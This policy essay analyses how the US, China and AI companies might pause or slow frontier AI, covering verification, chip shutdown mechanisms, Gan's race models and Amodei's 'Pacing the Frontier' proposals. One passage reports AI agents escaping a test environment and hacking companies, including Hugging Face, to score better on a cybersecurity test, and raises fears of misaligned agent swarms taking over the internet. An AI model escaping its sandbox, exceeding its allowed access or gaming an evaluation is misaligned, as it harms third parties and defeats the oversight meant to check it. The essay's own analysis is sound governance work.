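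Exposed data centres are still less tempting targets than exposed missiles. Destroying missile silos also destroys weapons that could be used to retaliate, whereas a country that loses its data centres can still send troops to seize the attacker's data centres. Striking data centres first therefore brings little military advantage. This would change if AI ran the country's armed forces, because an attack on its data centres could then prevent it from retaliating. Keeping military AI on separate, protected computers would reduce the danger, but inspectors would need to check that nobody was using those computers for a breakout.

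Some critics would rather give up the threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI systems and their suppliers more resilient and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

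Resilience would help a country survive a surprise from a rival that cheated, and would give it less reason to strike on suspicion. But resilience is hard to combine with Plan A. Air defences that protected a data centre from terrorists or a third country's drones would also protect it from the rival that was supposed to be able to destroy it. A government that installed them would look as if it were preparing to break out.

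### Taking the decision away from people

Davidson suggests that as the overhang grows, the parties could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval if the systems detect a violation. A cheater could then no longer count on its rival's president hesitating to strike.

The system would need an extremely low rate of false alarms. To catch a breakout that took 14 hours, it would have to check at least every few hours. Suppose each side's system checks once an hour, and each check has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, independent of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accidental attack would be 83%. At one in a million it would be 16%, and at one in ten million just under 2%. A hacker, or a third country that wanted to cripple both powers, could also try to trigger the system. The parties would also be giving AI systems control of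 weapons, even though they had signed the agreement because they did not know how to make AI safe.

Before automating the bombing, governments could try a milder response, withholding the coded messages that keep the chips running. If the chips needed new messages every day, a government that suspected a violation could withhold them for a day while inspectors investigated. If AI produced half of a country's output and everything restarted normally the next morning, the country would lose about 0.14% of a year's output to a false alarm. A government would then be much more willing to impose a one-day shutdown than to destroy its rival's data centres and lose its own.

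The parties could also agree in advance that each side's chips would stop by default unless the rival approved another day of use. A suspected breakout would then stop while the rival decided what to do. This would give each government an easy way to bully the other, so the agreement would need to limit how often either could withhold approval without showing evidence. The default would also fail against a cheater that had secretly disabled the mechanism. The other side could test for that with occasional shutdowns at random times, since chips that kept running without permission would be the clearest evidence of cheating it was likely to get.

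## What happens if only some companies or countries slow down?

The United States and China have no agreement to slow AI development. In 2026 many people at the leading American companies asked for one, and Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. A company or country that slows first is exposed to rivals that keep going, but it may also slow the rivals that learn from its work.

### The calls of 2026

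In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a way to pause AI worldwide. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the petition that followed, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, and said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said his company had helped shape the wording.

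In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons to slow down. AI had sharply sped up AI research since the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

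By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and have outside evaluators confirm that it is safe, not that they should halt. First, each company would give evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democracies would then agree on common limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. President Trump responded with many social media posts about winning. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) applauded his response. But the White House also published an accord that recommended similar access for evaluators, and took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

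Beijing was hostile to Amodei's plan for an AI slowdown. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took his essay as evidence that Washington wants to dominate AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

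Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and let the government block dangerous models.

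A week later, on 6 December, Amodei was more open to a pause. He wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) describes this move as a verifiable freeze. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), Amodei thought the chance of China joining was "very low" but worth trying for. He considered it more realistic that democracies would adopt controls that also held China back, and that China would limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party, which together would produce another kind of global slowdown.

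### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic announced several measures of its own with the November essay. It moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next Claude model from November to January, and it wants other companies to do the same (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, a period that could grow (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*). It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

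These measures probably delay dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay sets them back by only two or three days, though he thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect. Most progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's researchers keep working. The 14-day wait would matter more. If it applied throughout an intelligence explosion, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

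Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that to delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland supports the longer wait but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. Amodei seems to think the right choices at home could achieve much of this. They disagree mainly about how much safety research remains to be done, which nobody knows.

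### A leader that slows alone

A company that slows down alone has little effect on the frontier if several others are close behind. It makes its own models safer and loses customers, but AI progress in its country barely slows. A country that slows all its companies has a much larger effect, especially if foreign developers depend on those companies' work.

In the earlier example, a follower 60 points behind gains 2 points a month from its own research and closes another 13.3% of the gap each month by copying. Both countries advance at 10 points a month. If the leader alone slows to 4 points a month, the follower also slows because it has less to copy. Its pace falls to about 5 points a month after a year and eventually to 4, and it never overtakes the leader.

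But the gap shrinks to 15 points. If the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about five months instead of twelve. A partial slowdown therefore slows both countries but uses up much of the time the leader would have to deal with an emergency. If the leader went slower than the follower's own 2 points a month, the follower would eventually pass it.

In Gan's full model, the leader keeps its lead only if it uses at least 0.85% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. At 0.85%, the leader stays ahead, but by the end it has no time left to respond to a surprise.

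The effect of a slowdown by American companies alone may depend on how much foreign developers copy from them. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese companies were closing the gap quickly by training on American models' answers without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The newsletter essay *America First* suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown the public. If the share is large, a slowdown by American companies alone might work nearly as well as a global one, and much sooner, though the essay describes this as speculation.

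By the same reasoning, Anthropic's release pause may protect the American lead better than its training delay does. A foreign company can't train on the answers of a model it can't use, while Anthropic can still learn from that model. But a release pause doesn't stop internal models from becoming dangerous or protect them from spies. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies could not keep their most capable systems safe from a foreign government, so China might get superhuman AI soon after they did. A country that slowed down while it improved its security might have a larger lead over China once superhuman AI arrived.

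Ordinary safety rules would set a country back much less than a halt would. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. It notes that most people who want a complete pause want a mutual one.

### When a safety rule makes the world less safe

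Gan's most surprising result is that a rule can lower the risk from a country's own AI while raising the risk for the world. With the model's illustrative numbers, a race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The table shows how that chance changes if only the leader adopts a rule. The last two columns split the total by which country's AI causes the catastrophe, and some figures are rounded.

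| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | From leader's AI | From follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Limits the risk it runs each month | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Delays using new models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Spends 25% of compute on safety without cutting capability research | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Spends 25% on safety and 5% on capability research | 41% | 11% | 31% |
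| Halts for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |

Without a follower, the monthly risk limit would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the delay in using new models would lower it to 68%. When a follower is racing, both policies do harm because of when they slow the leader down.

Gan assumes that three quarters of the risk comes in the second half of the rise in capability. At full speed, the leader covers that half in the last 3 of 18 months. A monthly risk limit allows fast progress early on, when the systems are fairly safe, and then slows the leader just before the end. The follower keeps copying and catches up while knowing only half as much about safety. Both countries then run extremely dangerous systems at the same time. In a full-speed race, the leader finishes before the follower catches up, and Gan assumes that this ends the danger from both countries.

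The rule that leaves 5% of compute for capability research slows the leader from the beginning. Much of the delay therefore comes while systems are less dangerous, which gives safety researchers more time before the danger grows. The follower also has less to copy in those early months. But cutting capability research further, from 5% to 0.85% of compute, raises the global risk from 41% to 67%, almost all of it from the follower's AI.

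The AI Futures Project, which proposed these kinds of rules, had argued for slowing down late, when smarter AI systems could help with safety research. Gan leaves that benefit out of the calculation, in which a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge however capable the AI is. A large enough benefit could reverse the ranking. But the project acknowledged that slowing down early may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models. By December, Lifland preferred limits on research compute to rules that block a model once it reaches a set level of capability.

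Amodei's proposed waiting period is the same kind of rule as Gan's delay in using new models. Anthropic's own wait of fourteen days is much shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested, so it probably adds little global risk. A law that let an agency extend the wait to many months, while China had no such rule, could add much more. A limit on research compute, or a requirement to spend more on safety, would be a safer place to start.

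The monthly risk limit and the delay make catastrophe more likely only under the assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a race, 99% with the monthly risk limit and 97% with the delay. The better rules also help much less, leaving a chance of 86% with the 5% rule and 94% with a 12-month halt by the leader.

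The follower's own safety work then becomes far more important. With a similar rule that allows 7.7% for capability research, the chance of catastrophe is 90%. It falls to 51% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 35% if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety findings. A leader can publish those findings without an agreement, but it can't make its rival use them.

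### Promises between companies

Companies have tried to keep pausing first from putting them at a disadvantage by making their promises depend on safety tests or on each other's promises. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed "coordinated pausing." If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. Everyone would resume after meeting agreed safety conditions. Because the whole group would pause, the company that reported the failed test would not fall behind.

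Anthropic adopted a form of staged scaling on its own that year, promising not to train models beyond certain levels of capability until it had the safeguards those levels required, and to pause if necessary. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued. That worry is reasonable, but keeping the promise would have hurt Anthropic most in the circumstances it was made for. Afterward, competitors had less reason to believe any similar promise.

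A conditional promise can avoid some of this problem. Suppose each of three companies is willing to slow down if the other two do, and thinks each rival has a 70% chance of slowing, independently of the other. By that estimate, a company that slows first faces a 51% chance that at least one rival won't follow. If it instead promises to slow only after both rivals have signed, it risks very little, which makes the choice more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

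Somebody still has to be able to check whether the condition is met. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The AI Futures Project thinks companies could slow down together in small steps if they all trusted the risk assessments, but warns that a single company could leave and restart the race.

It is also hard to decide who must sign before a slowdown begins. If only American companies must sign, they remain exposed to Chinese ones. If every frontier developer in the world must sign, the least willing can prevent the slowdown from starting. Amodei's statement of 6 December amounts to a promise to slow down if every frontier developer agrees to, and he doubts that China will meet that condition.

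American companies also face antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A good purpose may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding and argued that the ban protected public safety. A court might treat a narrow safety standard more leniently than an agreement to train fewer models, but companies would still take a considerable legal risk. Amodei acknowledges some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

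Congress could create an exemption or impose the limits itself, so that companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. In the meantime, a company can announce its own limits and invite others to match them. Amodei relies on this method, calling it a "race to the top". When Anthropic hires people who chose it for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

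In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic influences others by setting a good example, but objects that it also pushes them to build superintelligence faster. Amodei concedes that a company can have some of that positive influence without being the leader. If so, the wish to set a good example is a weak reason for Anthropic not to slow down further.

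### Widening the lead first

A larger lead would let American companies slow down for longer before China caught up. Amodei wants the US government to keep tight controls on chip exports while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports for this purpose. Anthropic had argued earlier that the American lead in compute was already substantial, and that the main task was to avoid wasting it.

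Gan estimates that if the leader halts alone, a 29% chance of catastrophe remains after 12 months of safety work, and that such policies could lower it. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter would let the leader halt for about six weeks longer and lower the chance to 24%. Halving the rate at which the follower copies would add about three months and lower it to 18%. Gan doesn't estimate what either policy would cost or whether it would work. Protecting models and algorithms also seems less hostile than withholding chips, because every country expects its rivals to guard their own secrets.

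But in Gan's agreement game, a larger lead can give the follower less reason to cooperate. Suppose chip controls slow the follower's research by a quarter and raise the leader's expected share of control after a race from 50% to 55%. The controls add 1.5 months to the time available to respond at the start of a pause, but they increase the time the agreement needs by about 2 months. The agreement would then be slightly weaker than before, even though the leader was further ahead.

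Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might act out of fear. The oil embargo of 1941 weakened Japan's ability to fight a long war, but it also gave Japanese leaders a reason to attack before their reserves ran out. China depends much less on American chips than Japan did on American oil, so the comparison is limited. Still, a government that expected to fall permanently behind would have more reason to sabotage its rival's data centres.

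Chip controls could also weaken later inspections. If they lead China to build its own chips, China will depend less on foreign technology, and inspectors will no longer be able to trace those chips through foreign suppliers' records. Washington could offer to relax the controls once China accepts inspections, which would give Beijing a clear reason to join. But Chinese commentators have noticed that Amodei wants to keep the export controls while asking for cooperation.

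### Might the follower want to stop?

A country that expects to lose an AI race might do better if everyone stopped, though people who oppose a pause often assume that the laggard has the most to gain by cheating. The naval treaties allowed Japan a navy twice as strong, relative to America's, as it could expect by 1944 from open competition. If Chinese leaders think their position will worsen, they have a reason to agree to a freeze soon. Amodei points out that they also have their own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls.

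A follower that is unlikely to win adds danger by racing and gains little. In Gan's model, if the leader's success does not end the danger from the follower's AI, a race carries a 99% chance of catastrophe. If the follower stopped before reaching the dangerous levels, the chance would fall to 75%, all of it from the leader's AI, but the follower would have to accept that its rival alone would build superintelligence.

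The follower's share of control after the pause therefore matters a great deal. Gan's game gives each country the same share after a pause as after a race. Suppose the follower would get only 20% after a race, with the other payoffs unchanged. If it also gets 20% after a pause, the two countries need a window of about 22 months to respond to a breakout, but they have only 12. If the pause guarantees it half, the follower is much easier to satisfy and needs only about 3 months. But the leader, which expected 80%, is now tempted to cheat, and its side of the agreement needs about 22 months. A 60:40 division after the pause would satisfy both countries at the start.

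A leader might also suspect that the follower wants to stop only until its position improves. China could sign an agreement while it is behind, build up its chip industry, and leave once it has closed the gap in compute. The Soviet Union and Japan both left arms limits when they thought it suited them. If Chinese companies are catching up quickly, as some reports suggest, Beijing may see little reason to stop now.

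Lifland would test China's intentions by having the United States pause first and try hard to negotiate an agreement during the pause. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. In the 60-point example, a three-month halt would cut the gap to 35 points and leave nine months before the follower caught up. If the leader then returned to full speed, it would regain more than half of its lost lead within six months, because the follower moves more slowly when it has less to copy.

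A nine-month halt would be far riskier, because the follower would be only about 8 points behind. The United States would therefore need to set a deadline for the talks before it stopped and keep its researchers and data centres ready to restart.
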